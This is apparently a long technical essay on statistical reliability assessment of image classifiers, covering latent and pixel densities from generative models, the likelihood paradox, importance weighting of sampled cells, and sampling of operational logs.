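An autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, its *code*, and the assessor can fit a kernel density estimate to the codes instead of the pixels. Silverman judged how many samples a density estimate needs by how many it takes to estimate the peak of a normal distribution. By that test, MNIST has just enough training images for the eight-number codes that Zhao and colleagues used, but CIFAR-10 has far too few for 16-number codes.

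The cell model also needs the probability of a region of pixel space, because the classifier works on images. Even with a good density over codes, the assessor still has to convert the density of a code into that probability.

### How a variational autoencoder works

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an *encoder* that turns an image into a code and a *decoder* that turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both to make the output as close as possible to the original. The code is much shorter than the image, so it can hold only what varies most from one image to the next, such as the slant and thickness of a digit.

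An ordinary autoencoder can scatter its codes widely and leave gaps that decode to nonsense. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) adds noise to prevent this. For each image $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for each of the $d$ latent coordinates. During training, the VAE draws a code $z$ from the normal distribution with these parameters and passes it to the decoder, which returns an image $D(z)$. Training minimises the average of

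$$\|x - D(z)\|^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_k^2\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the image's code distribution is from a standard normal distribution. It is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, so it pulls the codes of all images into one cloud around the origin. The reconstruction error pushes the codes of dissimilar images apart, because the decoder can't reconstruct two dissimilar images accurately if their noisy codes overlap. As a result, nearby codes usually decode to similar images.

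If the KL term dominates, the encoder outputs the same code distribution for every image, which is called *posterior collapse*. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022), which describes a testing method from the same research group, normalises the encoder's outputs to avoid this. An assessor should check for collapse, since it gives every image nearly the same density and makes any profile look flat.

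After training, the assessor encodes every logged image, keeps the means, and fits a kernel density estimate $g(z)$ to them. The testing paper uses each image's $\sigma_k$ as its kernel width, so the assessor doesn't have to choose a bandwidth. But $\sigma_k$ depends on how precise the latent coordinate must be for the decoder, so it may not give the right amount of smoothing for a profile.

### From codes to weighted balls

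Dong and colleagues decode a code into a "clean" image in pixel space, then take all the images that differ from it by at most a fixed radius in every pixel value. This set is a *ball* when distance is measured by the largest difference in any one pixel, though it is shaped like a cube. The radius is small enough that every image in the ball should have the same correct label. They estimate the ball's failure probability by testing perturbed images inside it, and weight the ball by the density of its code.

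If $w_i = g(z_i)$ is the weight of ball $i$ and $\lambda_i$ its failure probability, the estimate for the classifier is the weighted average $\sum_i w_i\lambda_i / \sum_i w_i$. Because the sum is divided by the total weight, only the ratios between the weights matter and no cell volume is needed.

Compression doesn't reduce the amount of failure testing. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a VAE may make the profile easier to learn, but the cells to test are still in pixel space, and there are as many of them as before.

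### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments

In 2021 Zhao and colleagues divided the latent space itself into cells, with a size of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.125 for CIFAR-10. They ranked the cells by estimated probability and tested only the most probable, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. They calculated each cell's failure probability by averaging over pixel-space balls around many samples from that cell. For MNIST the weighted failure probability was 0.037, compared with an unweighted average of 0.107. For CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.234 and 0.238.

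The published results don't give the total probability of the tested cells, and it may be tiny. If the MNIST codes followed the standard normal distribution that VAE training pushes them towards, the densest possible cell with sides of 0.1 would have a probability of about $6\times10^{-12}$. The top 170,000 cells would then hold about one millionth of the profile. With sides of 0.2, they would hold about 0.03%. Real codes form clusters, so the true share could be much higher. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding cells until they hold, say, 99% of the probability and conservatively counting the rest as certain failures. If coverage is near these figures, that rule would put the failure probability close to 1, so 0.037 describes only the densest part of the latent space. Testing more cells is slow, since 170,000 cells take about 20 hours at 0.43 seconds each.

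In the 2022 version of their paper, Dong and colleagues dropped the latent grid. They made one ball for each image in the dataset, drew $k$ of them at random with replacement, and took the weighted average over the sample. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. They also compared ordinary training with *adversarial training*, in which the classifier learns from images perturbed to mislead it.

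| Data and classifier | What was tested | Weighted failure probability | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2021 | 170,000 most probable latent cells | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| MNIST, 2022 | 70,000 randomly drawn balls | 0.00047 | 0.024 |
| MNIST, 2022, adversarial training | 70,000 randomly drawn balls | 0.00018 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, 2021 | 23,000 most probable latent cells | 0.234 | 0.085 |
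| CIFAR-10, 2022 | 25,000 randomly drawn balls | 0.315 | 0.085 |
| CIFAR-10, 2022, adversarial training | 25,000 randomly drawn balls | 0.097 | 0.163 |

The MNIST estimate fell 77-fold between the two versions. The classifiers had the same training and test errors and the codes had eight numbers both times, so the change must come mainly from the procedure. The later estimate is also surprisingly low. The classifier mislabels about 0.8% of all 70,000 images (0.51% of the training images and 2.35% of the test images), but the estimated failure probability for perturbed images is one-sixteenth of that. Two likely reasons are that the densest codes belong to the most ordinary digits, and that decoding smooths away the oddities that make a real digit hard to read.

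Dong and colleagues explain the small gap between the weighted and unweighted CIFAR-10 figures by a fairly flat profile. A flat profile would have this effect, but so would uneven weights that have nothing to do with failures. With bars for averages over the tested balls,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \bar\lambda + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\lambda)}{\bar w},$$

so the two averages agree whenever the weights and the failure probabilities are uncorrelated. This could easily happen if the codes say little about what is in the picture. The testing paper grouped the codes of CIFAR-10 images into clusters and compared the clusters with the true classes. On a scale from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match, the score was 0.105, compared with 0.565 for MNIST. Those CIFAR-10 codes had eight numbers instead of 16, which may have made them worse.

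### The robot experiments

Dong and colleagues also applied the 2022 procedure to two robots. The first was a simulated underwater vehicle on inspection missions, which had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Each camera image has 196,608 values (256 by 256 pixels in three colours), which the VAE compressed to eight. Since a ball needs a single correct label, the researchers removed images showing more than one kind of object. Removing them makes the assessment easier but changes the profile, because a real mission would include such scenes. With a radius of 0.06, the weighted and unweighted estimates were again close, and adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability.

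The other robot was a real wheeled vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its mean average precision on ordinary test images from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn, based on this result, that adversarial training can make a system less reliable if it lowers accuracy too much.

They conclude that the weighted estimate is much more informative than the test error or the unweighted average alone. The image experiments couldn't check this against a true profile because none was available. The datasets served as their own profiles, and CIFAR-10 contains exactly 6,000 images of each of its ten classes, an even split that no camera in use would record. In a further study on a medical decision tree with 11 inputs, the model's estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 plain random samples. This supports the calculation in low dimensions but doesn't test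 the latent weights for images.

The testing paper partially checks the fitted density by drawing 1,000 codes from it, decoding them, and comparing the resulting pictures with the training images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This distance compares the means and covariances of features that a pretrained network extracts from two sets of images. It was 0.40 for MNIST and 0.29 for CIFAR-10, against 13.7 and 12.1 for codes drawn evenly from the latent space. The fitted density is clearly better than a flat one, but this is a weak test. An error in the frequency of a rare condition, such as snow at 0.1% instead of 1%, would hardly change the means and covariances but could greatly affect the estimated failure probability.

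### The density of a code depends on the encoder

Suppose, to start with, that an encoder is invertible, so that every image has its own code and no information is lost. Take a small pixel-space cell with volume $v$ around the image $x_i$. The encoder maps this cell to a region of latent space with volume $|\det J(x_i)|\,v$, where $J(x_i)$ is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at $x_i$ and its determinant measures how much the encoder stretches volume there. An image lies in the cell exactly when its code lies in the region, so both have the same probability:

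$$p_i \approx f(x_i)\,v = g(z_i)\,|\det J(x_i)|\,v .$$

Weighting by $g(z_i)$ alone is therefore correct only if the encoder stretches all parts of image space equally, which VAE training does not ensure.

The delivery fleet from the first example, whose correct failure probability is 0.00345, shows how much this can matter. Suppose each image has a single latent coordinate and each group's codes are spread evenly over its own interval. The assessor tests one ball from each group and weights the two balls by density.

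| Length covered by day codes | Length covered by night codes | Day density | Night density | Weighted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00345 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00545 |
| 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0255 |

Density times length gives 0.95 and 0.05 in every row, so the probability of each group stays the same, but the weighted failure probability changes more than sevenfold. The effect is stronger in more dimensions. An encoder that stretches one group of images by 50% in each of eight coordinates divides that group's density by about 26.

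Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, examine the common practice of flagging an input as anomalous when its density is low. They show that a change of coordinates can alter densities almost without limit. Under weak assumptions, an invertible change of coordinates can turn any distribution into a uniform one, in which every input has the same density. In one dimension, replacing each value by its percentile does this. They also construct coordinate changes that give each point any chosen density by altering just one coordinate. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives numerical examples in which a density-based search for unusual events fails after a change of coordinates.

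Retraining a VAE changes the coordinates of its latent space. Two encoders trained from different random initialisations can reconstruct images equally well but stretch different parts of image space, so the assessor would get two different failure probabilities from the same log and classifier. The pull towards a standard normal distribution doesn't prevent this, because it constrains the overall shape of the cloud of encoded images but not which images end up in its dense centre. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of failure estimates from several encoders. The experiment would be easy because it needs no new labels, and a large spread between the estimates would show that the weights can't be trusted.

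### Images that share a code

A real VAE also discards information, so many images have nearly the same code. The probability of ball $i$ then has two factors:

$$P(x \in \text{ball}_i) = P(z \in Z_i)\; P(x \in \text{ball}_i \mid z \in Z_i),$$

where $Z_i$ is the set of codes of the images in the ball. A latent density can help with the first factor. The procedure leaves out the second, which is the share of images with these codes that actually fall in the ball. It would cancel from the weighted average if it were the same for every ball, but plain scenes leave much less to vary than cluttered ones.

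The share of real underwater images that lie in the ball around their own reconstruction must be close to zero. The ball has a radius of 0.06, and an image is outside it if even one of its 196,608 values differs from the reconstruction by more than that. The VAE's reconstruction error on test images was 0.0030. If this is the mean squared error per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical value is off by 0.055. With normally distributed errors, about 28% of the values would then be off by more than 0.06. Dong and colleagues note that the reconstructions blur the background, which they consider less important. But the classifier will receive images with sharp backgrounds in use, and tests in these balls don't show how well it handles them.

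Centring each ball on the original image would solve this problem, but the balls would still not cover pixel space exactly once, as cells do. Two images with similar codes decode to similar pictures, so their balls can overlap, and a failure in the overlap counts twice. Almost every new image falls into a gap between the balls. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that building the set of balls from the data introduces a bias. Their variance formula covers only the random choice of $k$ balls, so it doesn't measure this bias.

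The details that the encoder drops may be the ones that cause failures. Training rewards a VAE for getting most pixels about right. A distant pipe of 10 by 10 pixels fills 0.15% of an underwater image, so omitting it hardly raises the reconstruction error. Images with and without the pipe then get almost the same code and weight, even if the classifier handles them very differently. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing* notes that generative models also tend to filter out small perturbations. Its method therefore uses the latent density only to choose where to test and looks for failures in pixel space.

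The training figures suggest that the underwater codes may carry very little information about their images. The underwater VAE's average KL term, which is an upper limit on the information a noisy code carries about its image, was 1.73. If that is the total over all eight coordinates, the limit is 2.5 bits, enough to distinguish five or six groups of images. If it is an average per coordinate, the limit is about 20 bits. If the limit is 2.5 bits, the flat underwater profile could be largely due to the compression.

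### Densities over pixels

Other neural networks estimate a density directly over pixels, which avoids the return trip from the latent space. A *normalizing flow* is an encoder that really is invertible, so its codes have as many numbers as the images have pixel values. If $e$ is the encoder and $q$ the density of the codes, usually a standard normal, the density of an image is

$$\log f(x) = \log q(e(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial e}{\partial x} \right| .$$

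The determinant is the stretching correction that the latent procedure omits. Computing the determinant of a matrix with thousands of rows for every image would normally be too slow, so flows use layers whose determinants are quick to compute. A typical layer copies half of the values unchanged and feeds them into a network that determines how to scale and shift the other half. The determinant is then the product of the scaling factors. Training maximises the average of $\log f(x)$ over the training images.

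A VAE also implies a density over pixels, but the exact value is an integral over all codes. Training instead uses a lower bound,

$$\log f(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log f(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL},$$

where $z$ follows the encoder's distribution for $x$ and KL is the divergence from the training formula. Unlike the density of a code, the bound includes the reconstruction error, so it is low for an image that the decoder reproduces badly. The gap between the bound and the true value varies between images, so the ratio of two bounds may be far from the ratio of the two densities.

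A diffusion model allows a similar calculation. Its noise-removing process has a deterministic counterpart, in which each image follows a fixed path to pure noise with some velocity $u$. Its density is

$$\log f(x_0) = \log f_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \operatorname{div} u(x_t, t)\, dt ,$$

where $x_T$ is the end of the path, $f_T$ is the known density of the noise, and the divergence measures how fast the paths spread apart. The model is then a flow with infinitely many tiny layers.

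*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) introduces a way to track an image's density while a model generates it with random noise, without extra computation. For 512 images generated by each of two CIFAR-10 models, the estimates correlated with the values from the deterministic path at 0.996 and 0.999. The two methods therefore assign the highest densities to nearly the same images.

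Any of these densities could in principle give cell probabilities, but the assessor would have to integrate over the cell, not just use the density at its centre. A CIFAR-10 cell with sides of 0.1 spans about 26 grey levels in each of 3,072 dimensions, and it contains both clean photographs and very noisy versions of them, whose densities are bound to differ enormously.

### Unfamiliar images with higher densities than familiar ones

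In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs. They then used it to calculate the densities of images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The house numbers received higher densities than the CIFAR-10 photographs, although a good model of the training data might be expected to give them very low ones.

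The researchers report densities in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical house number is about $10^{994}$ times that of a typical photograph. If an assessor used these densities as weights, one stray house number in a log of 50,000 photographs would determine the failure probability on its own.

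The same happened with handwritten digits under a model of clothing pictures, and with house numbers under models of celebrity faces and of ImageNet. VAEs and a model that predicts one pixel at a time gave similar results, and averaging five flows didn't help. But a flow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits under the CIFAR-10 model.

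Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to pixel variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but pixel values in the house-number images vary less around them. If the log density falls off from a peak near the common average, the less variable set lies closer to the peak and gets higher densities. To test this, they moved the pixel values of images towards mid-grey, and the densities rose as predicted. Their derivation is a rough approximation and applies to flows that stretch every image by the same factor, but these flows showed the effect too.

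Serrà and colleagues offer a related explanation based on complexity, in which images that compress into small files get high densities whatever they show. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same bias in rectified flows, a newer relative of diffusion models. On a dataset of faces, Karczewski and colleagues found a 97% correlation between a diffusion model's density estimates and the amount of information in the image. When they searched for the images with the highest densities, they got cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level, although the training data contained no cartoons.

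These models almost never generate such images, because a high density over a tiny volume gives very little probability. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, about $10^{667}$ times the density at a typical point. Yet nearly every sample lies about 55 units from the origin, where there is far more volume. House numbers may similarly occupy a small, dense region that the model almost never samples. Le Lan and Dinh therefore argue that density would be an unreliable guide to anomalies even if a model had learned it perfectly.

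Researchers are still working on remedies. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several, such as dividing by the density under a second model or correcting for complexity. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes another that combines the density with an estimate of the local intrinsic dimension. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) disturbs images more strongly when they are less like a stored set of familiar ones, which restores the expected order on standard benchmarks. These methods produce scores for recognising unfamiliar images, which an assessor could use to flag demands outside the profile. The scores can't replace cell probabilities because they don't add up to 1 over the cells.

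### Recent densities for natural images

The best recent models at least give repeatable densities. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained two networks on separate parts of ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The two networks gave nearly identical log probabilities for the same images. This is an advantage over latent codes, because retraining a network doesn't change the pixel coordinates. But both networks could share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) still describes calibrated image likelihoods as hard to estimate.

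In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), Guth and colleagues also found that probability varies greatly with what an image shows. The most probable images typically show a single object on a plain background, and the least probable are densely textured. If a road-sign assessment used densities as weights, it would consist almost entirely of signs against a clear sky. Each image of a cluttered junction is very improbable, but there are so many different ones that together they may make up a large part of the profile. Measuring their share would require summing over all their cells, and there are too many to test.

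A shortage of data limits diffusion models too. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Resolving memorization in empirical diffusion model for manifold data in high-dimensional spaces* that a diffusion model that fits its training objective perfectly only reproduces its training images. At each noise level, its distribution is a Gaussian kernel density estimate around slightly shrunken copies of the data, and the bandwidth goes to zero as the noise disappears. Such a model would give zero probability to every cell that contains no training images, just as raw counts do. Real networks produce new images because they fit imperfectly. Lyu and colleagues get new images from the perfect model by replacing the last part of noise removal with a single step, and they prove that the result is close to a kernel density estimate on the surface where the images lie.

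If that surface has $d'$ dimensions and there are $n$ training images, the Wasserstein distance between the model's output and the true distribution shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(d'+4)}$, whatever the number of pixels. The distance between the training images themselves and the true distribution shrinks as $n^{-1/d'}$. With 60,000 images and 13 dimensions, these expressions equal 0.27 and 0.43, a modest gain for the model if unknown constants are ignored.

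No published assessment appears to have used a flow or a diffusion model to weight cells. Software testers use generative models for other purposes. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compares three types, including VAEs and diffusion models, as sources of new test images that a classifier gets wrong. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) uses corrupted MNIST digits to estimate a classifier's accuracy at different places in a latent space. This gives something like a cell failure probability for each place, but the paper does not estimate weights.

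An assessor could get weights from a generative model by drawing a million images from it and counting how many fall in each coarse cell, such as "night" or "snow". The resulting shares are probabilities, so they don't depend on the coordinates, and the assessor never has to evaluate a density. But the model learned its frequencies from the log, so counting the logged images is simpler for cells this coarse.

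## Weighting sampled cells and correcting unrepresentative data

The failure probability per demand is a sum over all cells. With images, nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the cells, so the assessor has to estimate the sum from a sample. Each sampled cell's weight depends on how likely the cell is to receive a demand and how likely it was to be sampled.

### How the draw determines the weight

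Suppose the assessor draws $k$ cells with replacement, and cell $i$ has probability $q_i$ of coming up at each draw. Multiplying and dividing each term of the cell formula by $q_i$ gives

$$\lambda = \sum_i p_i \lambda_i = \sum_i q_i\, \frac{p_i}{q_i}\, \lambda_i .$$

The right-hand side is the average of $(p_i/q_i)\lambda_i$ over random draws, so the mean of this product over the sampled cells is correct on average. The ratio $w_i = p_i/q_i$ is the *importance weight*.

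If the draws follow the operational profile, $q_i = p_i$ and every cell gets the same weight. If all $m$ cells are equally likely to be drawn, cell $i$ gets weight $m\,p_i$. The delivery fleet gets 95% of its demands by day, so if the day and night cells are tested equally often, their weights are 1.9 and 0.1. The estimate is then $0.5 \times 1.9 \times 0.001 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.00345$, as before.

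The assessor can also oversample failure-prone cells and correct for it afterwards, which Zhao recommends for tests that must both find faults and measure reliability. The estimate would vary least if $q_i$ were proportional to $p_i\lambda_i$, but the assessor has to test to learn those products.

The weights are often known only up to a constant factor, as with densities in a latent space. The assessor can then divide by the sum of the weights, which gives $\sum_i w_i\lambda_i / \sum_i w_i$, known in survey statistics as the Hájek estimator. It has a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

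### The profile counted twice

The 2022 procedure for images has this form. It draws balls at random from those built on the dataset and weights each by the density of its code. But if the dataset follows the operational profile, as Dong and colleagues assume, the dense regions already supply more images and therefore more balls, so weighting by density favours them a second time.

To see the effect, let $g(z)$ be the density of the codes and $\lambda(z)$ the failure probability of the ball at code $z$. Each selected ball is a draw from $g$. As the dataset and the sample grow, the average of $w\lambda$ tends to $\int g\,\lambda\,g$ and the average of $w$ tends to $\int g\,g$, so

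$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i w_i} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\int \lambda(z)\, g(z)^2\, dz}{\int g(z)^2\, dz}, \qquad \text{whereas the target is} \quad \int \lambda(z)\, g(z)\, dz .$$

Suppose half of all demands fall in a region of volume 1, where the classifier fails 1% of the time, and the other half in a region of volume 10, where it fails 10% of the time.

| | Dense region | Sparse region | Failure probability per demand |
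|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1 | 10 | |
| Cell failure probability | 1% | 10% | |
| Density | 0.5 | 0.05 | |
| Share of demands, and of sampled balls | 50% | 50% | 5.5% |
| Share after weighting the balls by density | 91% | 9% | 1.8% |

The doubly weighted figure is a third of the true one. Double weighting gives too low a figure whenever the classifier does worse on unusual inputs, as one would expect it to. The error also tends to grow with the number of dimensions. Squaring a normal density and renormalizing it halves the variance, so for normally distributed codes the procedure assesses a profile that is too narrow. With eight latent coordinates, 43% of codes lie more than $\sqrt 8$ standard deviations from the centre, but they receive only 4% of the weight.

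If this is right, the equal-weight series that Dong and colleagues plot for comparison has the correct weights. They describe it as the result for a flat profile, but because the balls are drawn from the data, it reflects whatever profile the data follow. On MNIST with ordinary training, the equal-weight figure settles above the test error and is at least 50 times the density-weighted one. They attribute the gap to a very uneven profile. Equal weights would not fix the other problems with these balls, such as their blurred centres.

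This argument is derived from the published formula, and nobody has rerun the experiments to check it. It assumes that "randomly selected" means every image in the dataset had the same chance of being drawn. If the program spread its draws evenly over the latent space, density weights would be correct. The paper's listed steps draw from the balls built on the data, but a footnote describes the full population as non-overlapping balls that cover the input space. Density weights would suit a uniform draw from that population. The problem doesn't affect the two-dimensional example because it tests each of its 62,500 cells exactly once.

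### Class-balanced data

When a dataset doesn't follow the operational profile, a density fitted to it describes only the dataset. The importance weight is therefore the operational density divided by the fitted density.

The simplest case is a training set that people have balanced by class. If $P_{\text{op}}(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in operation and $P_{\text{data}}(y)$ its share in the dataset, every example of that class gets the weight

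$$w(y) = \frac{P_{\text{op}}(y)}{P_{\text{data}}(y)} .$$

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of stop, speed-limit and level-crossing signs, and the classifier mislabels 1%, 2% and 12% of them, respectively. The unweighted failure probability is 5%. If a fleet meets the three signs in the proportions 30%, 69% and 1%, the weights are 0.9, 2.07 and 0.03, and the weighted failure probability is 1.8%. The same weights can be used in a kernel density estimate, which multiplies each example's kernel by its weight and divides the total by the sum of the weights.

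The class shares in operation may come from road inventories or sales records. Without these, the assessor can estimate them from the classifier's own output on unlabelled images. Suppose tests show that the classifier labels 95% of stop signs and 2% of other signs as stop signs. If it gives that label to 11.3% of operational images, the true share $s$ of stop signs satisfies $0.95s + 0.02(1-s) = 0.113$, so $s$ is 10%.

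Both steps assume that images within a class look the same in operation as in the dataset. If collectors photographed stop signs by day but the fleet drives at night, correcting the class shares does not fix the mismatch in lighting. The assessor could weight by class and lighting together, but each added variable splits the data into smaller groups.

### Density ratios from a classifier

With unlabelled operational images and no short list of variables, it's usually easier to estimate the ratio of the operational and dataset densities directly than to fit each density and divide. Dividing compounds the errors in the two densities, and small errors in the denominator become large ones in the ratio.

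To do this, the assessor trains a second classifier to distinguish operational images from dataset images. Let $c(x)$ be the probability it gives that image $x$ came from operation, $f$ the operational density and $q$ the density of the dataset. With $n_{\text{op}}$ and $n_{\text{data}}$ training images from the two sources, Bayes' rule says that a perfectly calibrated classifier has

$$c(x) = \frac{n_{\text{op}} f(x)}{n_{\text{op}} f(x) + n_{\text{data}}\, q(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{n_{\text{data}}}{n_{\text{op}}} \cdot \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} .$$

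With equal numbers from each source, an output of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and an output of 0.8 gives a weight of 4.

The worst problem with latent densities is that they depend on how much the encoder stretches each part of image space. Density ratios also avoid this problem, because the stretching factor multiplies both densities equally and cancels. If the encoder discards information, the ratio of the two code densities is the average importance weight of the dataset images that share a code. That average is a reasonable weight if the system fails equally often on those images.

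The weights become unreliable when the two sources are too easy to tell apart. Classifier outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 are nearly equal but give weights of 99 and 999. If the fleet's camera compresses images differently from the dataset's camera, the classifier can separate the two sets by compression alone. Nearly all dataset images then get a weight close to zero, although compression may have little to do with failures. Training the second classifier on a few relevant features, such as brightness and type of road, avoids this, but the weights then correct only for those features.

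### Expert adjustment

Before a product launches, there may be no operational images. Experts can then estimate what share of images in operation will come from each broad group. Each example's weight is its group's estimated share divided by that group's share of the dataset. Dong and colleagues suggest weighting data points this way, or using a generative model to produce the missing examples.

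Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the same idea to language models at three levels. They give every task within a subdomain the same probability, then assign weights to subdomains and domains. Because they lacked real usage data, their experiments set these weights in proportion to the sizes of four benchmarks. Benchmark size is weak evidence of use, so these weights are placeholders, and they also vary them to see how the result changes. This seems the least one should do with an expert's estimate. If the delivery fleet's experts put night driving at between 5% and 10%, the failure probability lies between 0.00345 and 0.0059.

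### Effective sample size and missing inputs

Uneven weights make a sample less informative, because a few examples decide the result. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same variance, provided that failures are unrelated to the weights. It equals the actual number when all weights are equal.

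Suppose the bus company reuses 1,000 labelled images from the delivery fleet, 950 taken by day and 50 by night, and 80% of its own demands come at night. Each day image gets a weight of 0.21 and each night image a weight of 16, so the effective sample size is 78.

This also affects the 2022 procedure, whose variance formula divides by $k-1$ no matter how uneven the weights are. If the eight-number MNIST codes were normally distributed, density weights would reduce the effective number of balls from 70,000 to about 22,000, and the confidence interval should be about 1.8 times as wide. Dong and colleagues report an oscillating variance and a fairly loose bound for MNIST, and attribute both to the uneven weights.

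The effective sample size does not show whether a kind of input is missing from the dataset. If the dataset has no images of snow, reweighting the other images cannot add them. The weights may still be almost equal, in which case $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to the full sample size even though the estimate assumes the fleet never drives in snow.

The weights themselves can reveal the gap, if the assessor looks at them before dividing by their sum. Averaged over the dataset, exact importance weights give the probability that an operational demand is of a kind the dataset contains:

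$$\int_{q(x)>0} q(x)\, \frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\, dx = \int_{q(x)>0} f(x)\, dx .$$

An average weight of 0.99 means that 1% of demands have no counterpart in the data. Those demands are untested, so their failure probability could be anything from 0 to 1. If the classifier fails on 0.345% of the other 99%, the overall failure probability lies between 0.34% and 1.34%. This check is less exact when the weights are estimated, and dividing by the sum of the weights hides the missing 1%.

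### Sampling an operational log

If an operator has a large unlabelled log and can afford a few hundred labels, the assessor can do without densities. Each of the $N$ logged demands represents $1/N$ of the log. The assessor chooses the probability $\pi_i$ of drawing demand $i$, so its importance weight, $1/(N\pi_i)$, is known exactly. With $z_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, $n$ draws with replacement give the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate

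$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{z_i}{N\pi_i} .$$

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses this estimator to track how much rule-breaking content a platform's users see. It uses a model's risk score to choose which items get labelled, but never as a label.

Suppose a classifier is unsure about 1,000 of 10,000 logged images and gets 30% of them wrong, along with 0.5% of the other 9,000. The true failure probability is 3.45%. If the assessor labels 200 images, drawing each unsure image nine times as often as each confident one, they will find about 30 failures, compared with about 7 under uniform sampling. The standard error falls from 1.3 to 0.8 percentage points. But a single failure on a confident image adds 0.9 points to the estimate, because each sampled confident image represents many unlabelled ones.

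*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents an adaptive sampling method called DeepEST. It treats an image as suspicious if, for example, the classifier has low confidence in its label or the image is far from the training data. The first image is drawn at random. Once the sample contains a suspicious image, each later draw has an 80% chance of using weights that favour suspicious images and a 20% chance of being purely random. At each step, the method estimates the failure rate by adding the number of failures already found to the new result divided by its selection probability, then dividing the sum by $N$, the total number of images available to sample. The final estimate is the average of these step estimates.

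One MNIST classifier mislabelled 95 of 10,000 test images. When DeepEST used confidence to choose 200 images to label, it found about 45 of these errors on average, compared with 2 for random sampling. However, this version's estimates had a higher mean squared error than random sampling for all five classifiers tested, by factors from 1.2 to 7. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training data had an error 3 to 17 times lower than random sampling on three classifiers and up to twice as high on the other two. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so a twofold difference could be chance.

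The same researchers later compared DeepEST with seven other methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. In *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), DeepEST never ranked among the best three for estimation error in 24 comparisons. Simple random sampling did so in 12 and *stratified sampling* in 22. Stratified sampling divides the log into groups by confidence or a similar score, draws at random within each group, and computes

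$$\hat\lambda = \sum_{g} \frac{N_g}{N}\, \hat\lambda_g ,$$

where $N_g$ is the number of logged demands in group $g$ and $\hat\lambda_g$ the share of failures among those labelled. This is the cell formula again. The groups are cells, and the assessor gets their probabilities by counting the unlabelled log.

Stratification is more robust than sampling in proportion to the classifier's doubt, because every image in a group has the same weight. With doubt-proportional sampling, an image classified with 99.9% confidence is 500 times less likely to be drawn than one classified with 50% confidence, so it counts 500 times as much if it is misclassified. Guerriero and colleagues traced the worst outliers in their results to such confident mistakes.

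Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with 17 language models fine-tuned to classify program code. The table gives the typical error in estimated accuracy after 200 labels, with a range over the seven scores used to select inputs.

| Task | Simple random sampling | Best stratified method | DeepEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate code | 0.025 | 0.019–0.023 | 0.049–0.059 |
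| Finding admitted shortcuts in code | 0.034 | 0.021–0.030 | 0.049–0.088 |
| Finding security flaws | 0.034 | 0.028–0.033 | 0.084–0.096 |

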